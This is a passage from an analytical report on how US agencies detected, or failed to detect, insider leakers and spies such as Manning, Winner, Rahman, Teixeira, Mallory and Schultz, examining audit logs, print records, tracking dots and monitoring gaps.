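At Manning's slowest possible pace, the State Department would have had to stop her in about four days to limit the loss to what the paper spy took in 17 years, which means detecting her about 1,500 times faster. If she copied the cables in ten days, the limit would have been about 17 hours. The comparison holds even if the Snowden figure is far off, as the last row shows.

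Earlier detection reduces the amount copied only if the copying is still going on. Once Manning had the whole database, catching her a week earlier would not have prevented any cable from being copied, although it might have stopped her from sending some of them. Schulte, by the prosecutors' account, did all his copying in one day. The ten and a half months that followed were still harmful, because the CIA kept relying on tools that outsiders already had and had not prepared any plan for their exposure.

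Volume is also a poor measure of harm. Ames needed to reveal only a few names to get people killed, while many of Manning's cables were routine diplomatic reporting. A spy who knows which ten documents a foreign government wants may do more damage than someone who takes everything. The calculation therefore does not show that Manning caused a worse loss than Walker, whose cipher keys exposed a great deal of naval traffic that he never handled. It does show that a short undetected period is not evidence that an agency lost little.

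This is a problem for studies that measure only time. Herbig counts both Manning and Snowden, who look like security successes by that measure because each was active for less than a year. Weighting each case by the number of documents lost would make the years since 1990 look very different.

### Whether monitoring can win the race

Bulk copying is also the kind of theft that monitoring can catch most easily. Taking 20 documents a week looks like normal work, but almost no analyst has a reason to open thousands of cables in a day. The Durango Herald reported that investigators thought Snowden's copying was unsophisticated and "should have been easily detected." The House committee likewise said that automatically detecting malicious use of programs like Wget was one of several relatively simple changes that would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he could take.

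If the State Department had set an alert for any computer that fetched more than 1,000 cables from the server in a day, Manning would have set it off in about six hours, even at her slowest possible pace. A security officer who acted on the alert the same day could have limited the loss to a few thousand cables. With each further day of delay, Manning would have copied about 4,300 more.

An insider who knew about the rule could stay under the limit, but at 100 cables a day, copying the whole database would have taken nearly seven years, far longer than Manning's posting in Iraq. An alert like this can therefore reduce the loss even if it never catches anyone. Slower copying also gives a suspicious colleague or a defector more time to expose the thief before the copying is finished.

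Administrators are harder to cover with such a rule. A limit that suits an analyst would flag administrators constantly, while one loose enough for administrators would have let Snowden through, much as the NSA's alerts did. The agency could have flagged Wget, but administrators had legitimate uses for that too. Catching him would probably have required checking what he was copying and why, for example by having a second person approve transfers to removable drives. That would work only if the second person asked questions, and the colleague's question about Snowden's full drive seems to have had no effect.

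As with Hanssen, nobody was checking the State Department's log for misuse, and the CIA was not monitoring Schulte's network at all. Only the NSA had alerts running that might have caught the theft, but they missed Snowden, whose job partly involved moving files in bulk. Fast copying succeeded in 2010 and 2016 when almost nothing was in place to detect it, so neither case shows how it would fare against a well-run monitoring program.

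### What agencies changed afterwards

In late 2010, the State Department cut off access to its cable database from the Pentagon's secret network. The Pentagon disabled writing to removable media on most of that network's computers, except for approved users. These steps addressed the way Manning had taken the cables, and the wider monitoring requirements of Executive Order 13587 followed in 2011. They did not stop Snowden, who worked on other networks and had a computer with working drives.

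After Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up a list of security improvements called "Secure the Net." It included two-person control over transfers to removable media and fewer people with administrator privileges. Many of the items were unfinished in July 2014, more than a year after the first Snowden story, and four were still unfinished in August 2016. That month, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not fully put in place the technology to oversee its privileged users or effectively reduced their number. The FBI searched Harold Martin's home the same month.

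The CIA's task force said the agency had moved too slowly after breaches elsewhere in the government, and blamed "resource choices and cultural resistance" for the delay in extending monitoring to its specialist systems. It recommended that the CIA split up its hacking tools and the knowledge of how they worked, and give each part only to people who needed it. Most of the task force's other recommendations remain secret. In a 2020 letter, Senator Ron Wyden argued that Congress had been wrong to exempt intelligence agencies from the baseline cybersecurity rules that bind other federal agencies. The CIA has not said publicly how many of its specialist systems it now monitors.

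## Reality Winner and Asif Rahman: leakers identified from print records

Reality Winner took one report, whereas Manning and Snowden took so many files that their agencies struggled to count them. The FBI arrested her 25 days after she printed it. Investigators used print records at the National Security Agency (NSA) to identify her within days, but only after a news website had shown the agency a copy. Seven years later, investigators used similar records to identify Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, soon after two documents he had printed appeared on social media. He had been taking other documents home since the spring and passing them on privately, and there is no public evidence that anyone had noticed.

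### Three weeks unnoticed, then four days

Winner, a former Air Force linguist, joined an NSA contractor in Augusta, Georgia, in February 2017. In May she searched for and printed a Top Secret report about Russian attempts to hack American voting systems. The report was unrelated to her job, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2018). Most of the dates below come from the *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017) by Garrick, the FBI agent on the case.

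| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 5 | The NSA issues the report |
| May 9 | Winner prints it, and mails it to The Intercept a few days later |
| May 30 | The Intercept contacts the NSA about a planned story and gives it a copy |
| June 1 | The NSA tells the FBI |
| June 3 | FBI agents interview Winner at home; she confesses and they arrest her |
| June 5 | Garrick swears the affidavit; The Intercept publishes the report |

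The leak therefore went undetected for 21 days, until The Intercept's call revealed it. The NSA's system had recorded the printing on May 9, but nothing in the court papers suggests that it alerted anyone. If The Intercept had dropped the story, the NSA might never have discovered the leak.

The NSA might also have heard about the leak through a government contractor. Gizmodo, citing the search warrant, reported that an Intercept reporter had shown the contractor the document and mentioned that the envelope had an Augusta postmark. The contractor told the reporter the document was fake, then reported the conversation to a government agency. Both warnings came from The Intercept's efforts to check its story.

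Once the NSA had the copy, it worked quickly. Creases in the pages suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. The NSA audited everyone who had opened the report and found that six of them had printed it. It then examined their desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged emails with The Intercept.

Those emails had nothing to do with the leak. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* explained that Winner had asked for a podcast transcript and received a confirmation. She had written in March, about two months before she printed the report. The FBI was therefore partly lucky to have a clue that singled her out, though it could have interviewed all six people within a few days without it.

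The audit could not show that Winner had mailed anything. According to The Washington Times (2017), she at first denied sending the report, then confessed after the agents said they could prove she had printed it. The log gave the FBI a short list of suspects and some leverage in the interview, but the FBI learned from Winner herself that she had sent the report.

### Whether the yellow dots gave her away

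Many accounts instead credit tracking dots, tiny yellow marks that most color laser printers add to every page and that are almost invisible in ordinary light. TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), for example, repeats the report that dots on the leaked pages identified Winner, though it puts her case in the wrong year.

The *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*, from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, explains how to read the dots from one family of Xerox printers. The dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated all over the page, that encodes the date, the time and the printer's serial number.

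Each column that carries data stands for a number, which the reader finds by adding up the values of its dots. Below the top row, a dot is worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 or 1, depending on its row. A serial number takes several columns, with two digits in each. To write 53, the printer places dots at 32, 16, 4 and 1. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds a fifth in the top row. If a smudge hides one of the five, the count is even and the reader knows something is wrong. The leftmost column provides a similar check on the rows.

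The Intercept had published a scan of the printout, so anyone could try to decode the printer's tracking dots. By June 6, the day after publication, several outsiders had done so. Robert Graham of Errata Security (2017) explained how to zoom in on the white space, find the dots and enter them in EFF's online tool. The dots gave a print time of 6:20 on May 9, 2017, and the printer's serial number. Graham argued that the NSA could look up who had been using that printer at that minute.

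The date matches the one in Garrick's affidavit, so the dots were accurate and could have identified Winner, but Garrick never mentions them. The published scan can't have helped the FBI, which had arrested her two days earlier. The dots mattered to the investigation only if the NSA read them on the copy it received on May 30.

The printer's tracking dots may have helped the FBI identify Winner. Garrick states that the affidavit leaves out some of what the FBI knew, and the Los Angeles Times (2017) described the Justice Department as "cagey" about how it had identified her so fast. If the NSA's copy still had the dots, an investigator could have identified her from one line of the print log, without auditing anyone's email.

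The dots identify only a printer and a minute, so an investigator still needs the print log to get a name, and anyone who has the log can search it for the document instead. Vice's *How the New Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner Was Caught* said investigators would probably have checked who had printed or opened the file whatever the pages looked like. That search gave six names. The dots could at best have narrowed these to one, which the email check also did. If the NSA had already had Winner's name from the dots, it would have had less reason to search the other five people's computers, though it may have wanted a second line of evidence.

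The claim that the dots caught Winner is therefore unproven, and they aren't needed to explain how quickly the case moved. Hackett (2017), in *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner*, called the traces on her work computer a "far bigger giveaway." At most, the dots might have saved the NSA a day or two. Winner is unlikely to settle the question, since she told Michigan Public (2025) that a non-disclosure agreement still bars her from discussing anything in the document, and she may never have learned how the NSA searched its logs.

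Printer tracking dots matter less to a leaker than their fame suggests. If Winner had used a black-and-white printer, or The Intercept had retyped the report before calling the NSA, the NSA would have had no dots to read, but her name would still have been on the list of six people who had printed it.

### Asif Rahman's private leaks and his public one

Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016, and by October 2024 he was at the American embassy in Phnom Penh, Cambodia. On October 17 he printed two Top Secret documents, less than a day old, about Israel's preparations to strike Iran. He took them home, photographed them and sent the pictures to several people. One recipient passed the pictures on, and by October 18 the documents were on social media. Some accounts put the first post on October 17, perhaps because Phnom Penh is eleven hours ahead of Washington.

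The government confirmed within 24 hours that the documents were real. It also worked out which application the leaker had probably used to open them. The Dissenter's *US Prosecutors Unable To Persuade Judge That Accused CIA Leaker Must Stay* (2024) reports, based on a court filing, that when someone opens a document, the application creates a unique PDF with its own web address and logs the user.

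Investigators could then look for anyone who had opened both documents in the format that appeared online and printed both before the first post. In a filing quoted in The Intercept's *Israel Delayed Its Attack on Iran Due to CIA Leak, Prosecutors Allege* (2024), prosecutors said this applied to "only one user in the entire United States government." Investigators did not need to check anyone's email to narrow the list.

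A grand jury indicted Rahman on November 7, three weeks after he printed the documents. The FBI arrested him on November 12 as he arrived at work, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Pleads Guilty to Transmitting Top Secret National Defense Information* (2025). Investigators had probably identified him well before the indictment, but the date isn't public.

Meanwhile, Rahman deleted about 1.5 gigabytes of classified files from his folder at work and destroyed a phone and an internet router. None of this could remove his name from the application's records, which were on servers in Virginia.

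Rahman pleaded guilty on January 17, 2025, and the plea papers revealed that he had leaked more than the two documents. The table is based on the summary in The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution*.

| Documents | Where they went | Known response before his arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Five, spring 2024 | Unnamed people, privately | None |
| Ten, fall 2024 | Unnamed people, privately | None |
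| Two, October 17, 2024 | Unnamed people, then social media by the next day | Authentication within 24 hours, then a log search that gave one name |

For the first two batches, Rahman carried the printouts home in a backpack, made copies and altered them to hide their source. He then took the originals back to the office and shredded them. The papers date the second batch only to the fall, so some of it may have come after October 17.

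Rizzo confirms in *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty in leak of secret files on Israel* that prosecutors first disclosed these earlier leaks at the plea hearing. The government may have found them by going back through the logs once it had a suspect, or Rahman may have confessed to them. He began cooperating soon after his arrest, and his lawyers later objected that the government's request for a longer sentence relied "substantially on information that Mr. Rahman provided," according to The Intercept's *Feds Seek “Unprecedented” Sentence Boost for CIA Leaker* (2025). Their objection makes a confession more likely but doesn't prove that the government learned of the earlier leaks that way.

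Rahman's leak of the October documents went undetected for about a day, but he had gone undetected for between four and seven months since his first leak in the spring. No public evidence suggests that anyone would have looked for him if he had stopped after the first batch.

Rahman's two batches of documents offer about as close to a controlled comparison as spy cases allow, because the insider and the employer were the same. The comparison is imperfect because he printed the spring documents in Virginia and the October ones in Cambodia, and the plea papers do not establish that he used the same application for both. The CIA might also have had suspicions that it has never made public. Still, the most obvious difference between the batches is that someone posted the October documents online.

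The evidence against Winner shows a similar but weaker contrast. On November 9, 2016, shortly before she left the Air Force, she looked up whether someone could put a thumb drive into a Top Secret computer without being detected, and then put one in. The government never recovered the drive, and what she copied, if anything, is not public. Three months later she had a new job with access to Top Secret material, so apparently nobody had acted on the incident.

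### How one document narrows the search

Investigators who have a copy of the leaked document can replace a search of the whole workforce with a few short steps. The first two numbers below are illustrative, because the NSA did not say how many people could have opened Winner's report or how many did. The last two come from the affidavit.

| Step | People left | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with an account on the network | 100,000 | Illustrative |
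| Opened the leaked report | 2,000 | Illustrative |
| Printed it | 6 | Winner affidavit |
| Had email contact with the outlet | 1 | Winner affidavit |

The email check is useful only because it comes last. Suppose one employee in a hundred has emailed the outlet from work for some innocent reason. Searching for such emails first would give the agency 1,000 names. Among five innocent people who had printed the report, the expected number with such an email is 0.05, so even a request for a podcast transcript is a strong lead.

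A second leaked document narrows the search further. If 2,000 people opened both of Rahman's documents and each had an independent 2% chance of printing each one, about 40 would print the first and 40 the second, but on average only 0.8 would print both (2,000 × 0.02 × 0.02). In practice, the overlap would be larger, because an analyst who covers Iran might well print both. Rahman's documents had also been available for only about a day before they appeared online, which left little time for other people to print them.

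In covert espionage, investigators do not know which document to search for. Suppose the same agency has a million documents and six people print each one. Its log then records six million printings, including the spy's. Security staff can only look for odd behavior, which produces many false alarms.

Software that compared Rahman with his own past behavior might not have flagged his five documents in the spring. His work included collecting material for officials' briefing binders, so he probably had a legitimate reason to print secret documents.

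A covert case can become as easy to search as a public leak if the agency gets hold of a stolen document. A defector might bring one out, or a source in the foreign service might describe it well enough for an analyst to recognize. The agency has little control over when that happens, as with the file that exposed Hanssen. When a leak is published, the agency automatically gets a copy, though possibly after a long delay, as with WikiLeaks and Vault 7.

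The logs helped identify both leakers, but discovering the leaks depended on other people. Even an instant log search would have shortened Winner's 25 days by at most four.

### Leaks that stay unsolved

Quick arrests like these are not typical of leaks. When an agency thinks someone has leaked classified information, it can send the Justice Department a referral, known as a crimes report. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported 120 referrals in 2017 and 88 in 2018, compared with an average of 39 a year from 2009 to 2016. The Intercept (2021) reported 71 for 2019, and the U.S. Department of Justice counted 55 in 2020, bringing the four-year total to 334.

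A separate Intercept article (2021) noted that few of these referrals lead to a suspect, let alone a trial. Euronews (2019) also expected prosecutors to charge only a small percentage. An exact official rate is hard to find, but even 20 prosecutions would be only 6% of the 334 referrals made over the four years. All of the referrals came more than four years after the 2012 monitoring standards, so better logging had not made solving leaks routine.

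The numbers are a rough guide at best. Some referrals may concern the same leaker, and agencies may not refer every leak. The government may also know who was responsible and decide against a trial. Prosecutors in Winner's case told the court that her guilty plea spared them from having to declassify the report for a trial. Investigators therefore probably identify someone in more leaks than end in charges.

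Many leaks also leave much less evidence. If 20,000 people read a daily intelligence summary and one of them describes an item to a reporter over lunch, the log lists all 20,000 readers. The leaker did not need to print anything, and if they arranged the lunch on a personal phone, the agency's email records will not help either. If the reporter publishes only a paraphrase, and the same fact appeared in several reports, the agency may not even know which report's readers to investigate.

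Winner and Rahman were much easier to find. Both had printed recent documents that few others had printed, and in both cases the government saw images of the pages, so it knew which documents to look up. The images of Rahman's documents had been altered to hide who printed them, according to The Dissenter, but the logs still led to him. Leaks like theirs are more likely to end in a conviction, so arrest times in famous cases make leak investigations look faster than they usually are.

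## Jack Teixeira: a year of unnoticed posting and a week to arrest

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret intelligence on the chat service Discord for about 14 months before the first news story about it appeared on April 6, 2023. The FBI arrested him a week later. Another Discord user and Discord's billing records led the FBI to him, and government logs supported the case. On four occasions, the first in the summer of 2022, his colleagues had noticed him looking into intelligence he didn't need, but nobody gave security officials the full story.

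### When the posting began

Teixeira maintained classified computers for an intelligence wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. The job gave him access to JWICS, the network that carries the government's Top Secret intelligence. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI thinks he started posting as early as February 2022. At first he typed out paragraphs, and from about January 2023 he posted photographs of documents.

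Discord organizes its chat rooms into "servers," some of which are invitation-only. Perez (2023) reported in *Alleged Air Force leaker shared intel with foreign nationals, FBI says* that Teixeira used three of these servers, which had more than 150 members between them. How long he went undetected depends on which posts count as the start.

| Starting point | Time until the first news story |
|---|---|
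| January 2022, the start date prosecutors gave at sentencing | About 15 months |
| February 2022, the FBI's earlier assessment | About 14 months |
| January 2023, the first photographs | About 3 months |
| February 2023, when another user reposted one document | 5 to 9 weeks |

The February 2022 date fits Teixeira's messages from April 7, 2023, in which he asked another user to find and delete his posts from February 2022. The earliest search listed in a later government audit is from February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, though the audit's records may not go back any further.

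The last row counts against the idea that agencies quickly detect a public leak. By February 2023 a Top Secret document about the war was circulating outside the server where Teixeira had posted it, but there is no public sign that the government noticed for at least five weeks. An agency learns of a loss from a posted document only if someone who recognizes the material sees it and tells the agency. For most of the 14 months, Teixeira's audience was a group of online friends who liked getting the information, so his leak stayed almost as well hidden as covert espionage.

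### How the FBI got his name

By April 9, Aric Toler of Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, had traced the documents' spread from one Discord server to another, according to emptywheel's *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira*. FBI agent Lueckenhoff (2023) described what the FBI did next in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint*.

- **April 10:** Agents interviewed the user who had reposted the February document. The user said the original poster ran the server, called himself Jack, seemed to live in Massachusetts and claimed to be in the Air National Guard.
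- **April 12:** Discord gave the FBI the billing details for the account that ran the server. The name was Jack Teixeira, and the address matched the one on his Guard employment paperwork.
- **April 13:** The user picked Teixeira out of a set of photographs, and the FBI arrested him at home.

One government agency's logs showed that Teixeira had opened the document in February, about a day before the other user reposted it. Another agency's logs showed that he had searched classified reporting for the word "leak" on April 6, the day the story broke.

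The interview and the billing records therefore appear to have led the FBI to Teixeira, and the logs then corroborated the identification. This order is likely but not certain, because Lueckenhoff did not date the log checks and said that the affidavit left out some of what the FBI knew. The logs alone might have been enough to identify him. Dozens of documents had appeared online, and a search for people who had opened all of them could have produced a short list, as a similar search did for the two documents in Asif Rahman's case.

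The search for "leak" is good evidence against someone investigators already suspect, but it would have been a poor way to find Teixeira, because many innocent analysts probably searched for the same thing that day.

The fuller audit came after the arrest, on April 17, when another FBI agent, Luke Church, watched a specialist pull up Teixeira's searches across an intelligence network. Church's declaration, attached to the *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), described hundreds of searches, many about the war in Ukraine, and hundreds of classified documents that Teixeira had opened. On one day in July 2022, he had looked up several American mass shootings and the 1992 Ruby Ridge siege. None of this was related to his work fixing computers, and the records had existed for up to 14 months.

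### What Discord's records added

A government log can show that someone opened a document at work, but not that they posted it from home. In Reality Winner's case, the FBI relied on her confession for evidence of the leak itself. In Teixeira's, it could use Discord's records, which showed that he had sent more than 40,000 messages between November 1, 2022, and April 7, 2023, or about 250 a day.

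In some messages, Teixeira came close to confessing. In November 2022, another user asked whether something Teixeira had posted was classified, and he replied that everything he had told them so far was. He added that nobody in the group knew where he worked or how to identify him. Discord did have his name and home address.

Teixeira tried to destroy the evidence once the story broke. On April 7 he had another user ban him from a server, hoping that this would delete all his messages there, but the option deleted only the previous seven days of messages. The server he ran disappeared at about the same time, and prosecutors concluded that he had deleted it. Agents later found a smashed tablet, laptop and game console in a dumpster at his home. Discord still had enough of his messages to incriminate him, and he had no way to alter or delete the government's logs.

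Outside records like these help investigators identify a leaker and prove the case, but they do little to reveal a leak in the first place, because investigators normally need to know which account to ask about before they can demand its records. Their usefulness also depends on the insider being careless. Someone who had registered under a false name and never told friends about the Guard would have taken longer to find. A spy with a professional handler would be likely to take both precautions.

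### Four times colleagues noticed

The people around Teixeira had better chances to stop him than anyone at Discord or the FBI. The Air Force Inspector General found that members of his unit knew of four incidents.

| Date | What colleagues noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on Top Secret sites | Told his supervisor, with nothing in writing |
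| September 15, 2022 | He was viewing intelligence again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop such research; wrote a memo |
| October 25, 2022 | He asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others, apparently using Top Secret information | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives"; wrote a second memo |
| January 30, 2023 | He was viewing intelligence again | Wrote a third memo and told squadron leaders; security officials heard a much milder version |

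Nobody checked what was on the sticky note or whether Teixeira had shredded it. After the January incident, the squadron didn't give security officials any of the three memos, so the officials took no further action.

According to the Inspector General, three people understood they had to report what they knew and deliberately did not. Some feared that security officials would "overreact." The rules on whom to tell were also inconsistent, and some members thought telling a supervisor was enough. Many assumed that anyone with a Top Secret clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever they found there.

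The unit encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered, which made it harder for colleagues to tell what Teixeira shouldn't be reading. He was also on full-time federal duty, so formal discipline had to go through another squadron in Maryland. Supervisors could avoid that paperwork by writing an informal memo, and some airmen received repeated memos instead of formal discipline.

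The Inspector General judged that a proper report from any of the three would probably have led security officials to restrict his access, shortening the leak by "several months." This seems right, perhaps a little cautious. The September incident came nearly seven months before the first news story, and the October one more than five. If security officials had cut off his access after either incident, he would probably never have posted the photographs, which started appearing in about January. Even a full report on January 30 might have kept him from opening the February document.

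None of the four incidents strictly counts as discovery, because Teixeira's colleagues had seen a nosy airman and had no evidence that he was leaking information. An audit of his searches could not have proved a leak either, but it would have shown that the four incidents were part of a long habit. When a colleague reported Leandro Aragoncillo at the FBI in 2004, the report at least reached a security officer who could have checked the log, but at Otis the full account of the incidents never reached such an officer.

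### Whether monitoring failed or was hardly there

Teixeira told his Discord friend that he had begun taking documents home because he feared someone would catch him copying out text at work. The September confrontation over the note may have contributed to that fear. Printing should have made him easier to catch because it normally leaves a record, unlike handwriting. But the Air Force Inspector General found that the unit had no controls for monitoring print jobs and no rules about printed material.

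Security was even looser on the night shift. When there was no intelligence mission, a three-person crew was alone in the secure facility, mainly to monitor the air conditioning and answer the phones. Any of them could have printed many documents "without supervision or detection."

The case can be read as a failure of monitoring. The government had required monitoring on classified networks since 2012, and the logs recorded Teixeira's searches, yet he went unnoticed for more than a year. It may also be that this site did hardly any monitoring. The printers were unwatched, and the Inspector General found that the wing's information security program had done nothing meaningful before 2023.

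The second reading fits the evidence better, though the network's logging did work. No one seems to have had both the logs and the knowledge needed to interpret them. An agency outside Teixeira's unit could audit his searches, but he may have looked to it like any other cleared user reading Top Secret reports. His squadron knew his job was to fix computers, but there is no sign that it ever saw his search history.

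The kind of volume-based alert that could have caught Chelsea Manning would probably have missed Teixeira, because even 900 searches between late February 2022 and April 2023 would be only a little over two a day. An alert for reading outside his job duties might have worked, since computer support staff do not need to read intelligence reports to maintain the network. It would also have flagged any colleague who thought the weekly briefings encouraged them to read more, so somebody would have had to investigate each alert.

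The Air Force's Counter-Insider Threat Hub combines monitoring data with reports from commanders, personnel offices and the police. A concern had to pass through the wing's security office and then a higher command before it reached the hub. The background check for Teixeira's clearance had turned up some negative information that could have justified closer monitoring, but investigators did not routinely share such details with units.

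The case is therefore weak evidence about how well good monitoring works, but much stronger evidence of what an insider could get away with in 2022 at a site with Top Secret access, a decade after the standards came out.

### The sentence and the changes since

Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November, according to *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Massachusetts. The leak had already prompted a 45-day security review at the Pentagon and a State Department review that exposed another insider, Abraham Lemma.

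The Pentagon's review relied partly on a 50-question survey in which its organizations assessed themselves. As Defense One's *Pentagon will create office to monitor users and insider threats* (2023) reported, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin responded on June 30, 2023, with orders that included:

- a new office to oversee user activity monitoring and insider threats
- officers responsible for controlling Top Secret material, a post that the department's public policy had left optional
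- plans for equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices in secure rooms

A senior defense official also said the department needed to revisit how it tracked printing. Of these measures, print tracking is the most relevant to how Teixeira seems to have taken documents out. Phone detectors probably would not have stopped him, because he photographed the documents at home.

DefenseScoop reported that the new office was supposed to open within 90 days. The trade publication ClearanceJobs noted a sense of "déjà vu" because the 2011 national task force had much the same purpose.

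Public audits of whether the department carried out these orders are hard to find. The closest is an October 2025 GAO report on the risks from publicly available information about military operations and personnel. GAO found that eight of ten Defense Department components had not assessed threats across all the required security areas, which include insider threats. Some of the eight may have assessed insider threats but missed other areas, and GAO was not checking compliance with Austin's orders. There appears to be no public information on whether anyone now reviews the print jobs at Otis.

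## Kevin Mallory and Korbein Schultz: spies recruited online

Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, first heard from a Chinese recruiter on LinkedIn in February 2017, and the FBI arrested him four months later. That is very fast for covert espionage, but no public account attributes his detection to an audit log. Former colleagues reported him, customs officers found undeclared cash in his bags, and he then told the CIA about his Chinese contacts. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst also recruited online, sold military documents for about 21 months before his arrest in 2024. The government has not said how it identified him.

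### From a LinkedIn message to an arrest

Mallory was 60, spoke Mandarin and was a self-employed consultant in Virginia. He had worked undercover for the CIA and served in the Defense Intelligence Agency, which let him go in 2011, partly for sharing details of a proposal with a private contractor, according to the Virginia Gazette (2018). His security clearance ended in October 2012. By 2017 he was three months behind on his mortgage, as CBS News' *How a former CIA officer was caught betraying his country* reported, and his LinkedIn page advertised his national security background.

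The recruiter introduced him to a man who called himself Michael Yang and claimed to work for a think tank, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. In the affidavit for *United States of America v. Kevin Patrick Mallory*, FBI agent Green (2017) wrote that Chinese intelligence officers had used the academy as cover. Most of the dates below come from that affidavit.

| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
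| February | The recruiter contacts Mallory, who asks former CIA colleagues for introductions at the agency |
| March and April | Mallory visits Shanghai twice and receives $25,000 in cash |
| April 21 | Customs officers in Chicago find $16,500 he has not declared |
| By May 3 | He has sent Yang two documents |
| May 12 | He tells a CIA employee that he thinks Yang works for Chinese intelligence |
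| May 24 | He shows the FBI the phone Yang gave him, and incriminating messages appear |
| June 22 | The FBI arrests him |

The first documents that the government could date went to Yang after the customs search, and probably after Mallory's former colleagues had reported him. If this was his first betrayal, the CIA already had reason to suspect him when he began, so he had no undetected period.

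That probably makes detection look better than it was. His clearance had ended more than four years earlier, so unless someone else supplied the documents, he had presumably taken them by October 2012. He told Yang that he had blacked out the classification markings on one because "I had to get it out without the chance of discovery." He may have meant out of an office or through an airport. If he took the papers while he still had access, nobody noticed for at least four and a half years. The government issued its monitoring standards a month after his clearance ended.

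### Who noticed him first

At the trial, prosecutors said Mallory's scheme had unraveled at the airport, according to an Associated Press report in the Macau Daily Times. But the customs officers did not discover any espionage. They found Yang's phone, which Mallory said was a gift for his wife. They let him correct his declaration, charged him $188 on some electronics and sent him home.

The search may not have been random. Mallory later complained to Yang that it had been "dicey" when the officers "asked for me by name." If they did, somebody had probably flagged him before he landed. But he was pressing Yang for money at the time, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger.

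The suspicion most likely came from Mallory's former colleagues. Two of them testified that they found his requests for contacts suspicious and promptly told their superiors, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-CIA Contractor Found Guilty of Giving Secrets to China*. People around Jack Teixeira saw stranger behavior more closely, but security officials never received the full story.

Mallory's lawyers said the case existed only because he had "knocked on the front door of the CIA" to report the Chinese offer. According to defense filings, he first messaged a former colleague on February 22, before either trip (Kahn, 2018, *Accused Spy Kevin Mallory Goes to Trial*), so the airport search can't explain that first approach, though it may explain why he tried again in April. Prosecutors argued that he was building a cover story. The jury convicted him, and his lies to the FBI about the documents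 make an innocent explanation hard to accept.

The known warnings about Mallory came from people he had contacted, a border check and Mallory himself. Green's affidavit left out some of what the FBI knew, so a secret source may also have alerted the bureau, perhaps someone who knew about Yang. A workplace log is a much less likely source, because he worked for his own consulting firm.

### Evidence that discovers and evidence that convicts

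Digital evidence was still central to the case against Mallory, but nearly all of it was the kind that can help convict a spy if it survives until investigators know where to look. Evidence leads to a spy's discovery only if it reaches someone who is not yet looking for one.

The best evidence was on the phone. Mallory met the FBI in a hotel room, believing that the secure messaging app had deleted his conversations with Yang. When he demonstrated the app, part of the history appeared on the screen. An engineer who testified for the government thought the app had crashed at some point and kept messages it should have erased. In one message, Mallory offered to bring "the remainder of the documents" to China in June.

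The FBI copied the phone with his consent and recovered more messages by about June 2. It also found a handwritten index of eight documents and four of the documents listed, three of which contained classified information. Mallory had learned to hide a document inside an image. At least two documents had reached Yang, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*. CBS News reported that some of the information could have exposed a couple who had spied on China for the United States and whom Mallory had once supervised.

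A security camera at a FedEx store had recorded Mallory having the eight documents scanned onto a memory card. He paid the store to shred the paper copies, but agents found the card wrapped in tinfoil in his house on the day of his arrest. Two days later, the jail recorded a phone call in which he asked his family to look for the card.

The FedEx recording is comparable to an audit log. It captured the act clearly, but anyone without a reason to be suspicious would have seen only a customer scanning some papers. The phone messages were even less likely to raise an alarm, since they were encrypted on a device that Mallory controlled. He handed the phone over voluntarily. If he had stayed away from the CIA, the FBI might still have built a case from his colleagues' reports and the cash, but it would probably have taken longer.

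A jury convicted Mallory in June 2018. The judge threw out the counts of delivering and attempting to deliver secrets because prosecutors had brought them in the wrong district, but the conspiracy and false-statement convictions stood. Mallory received 20 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the result in 2022, according to Justia's *US v. Kevin Mallory* (2022).

### Schultz's downloads

Schultz is a better test of workplace monitoring, because he had a Top Secret clearance and took documents from government computers while spying. His duties included looking after classified documents and training other soldiers to handle them. Soon after he received the clearance, someone claiming to represent a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through a freelance work website.

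The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Korbein Schultz* (2024), describes the relationship almost week by week. The handler, whom it calls Conspirator A, began in June 2022 by asking what the United States could learn from the war in Ukraine about defending Taiwan. Schultz sent a draft on July 6 and received $200. Within a week the handler wanted documents that were not publicly available, and by August he or she was offering more money for anything with restrictive markings.

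The batches listed in the indictment add up to about 220 documents, which Schultz downloaded on 21 occasions between July 27, 2022, and June 14, 2023. He may not have sent all of them. When he was sentenced to 84 months in prison in 2025, the Justice Department said he had downloaded and passed on at least 92. It also said the conspiracy began in May 2022, a month before the date in the indictment.

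Schultz's indictment gives a total of about $42,000 in 14 payments and dates 13 of them, which add up to $39,379. The remaining payment would therefore be about $2,600. Schultz and his handler agreed to describe the transfers as "car customization."

Schultz's largest batch was only 28 documents, so a simple limit on volume would probably have missed him, as it would have missed Teixeira. The subjects were more unusual, since an analyst in an infantry battalion had little obvious need for manuals on intercontinental missiles and the F-22 fighter. However, software would have needed detailed information about his job to detect that mismatch.

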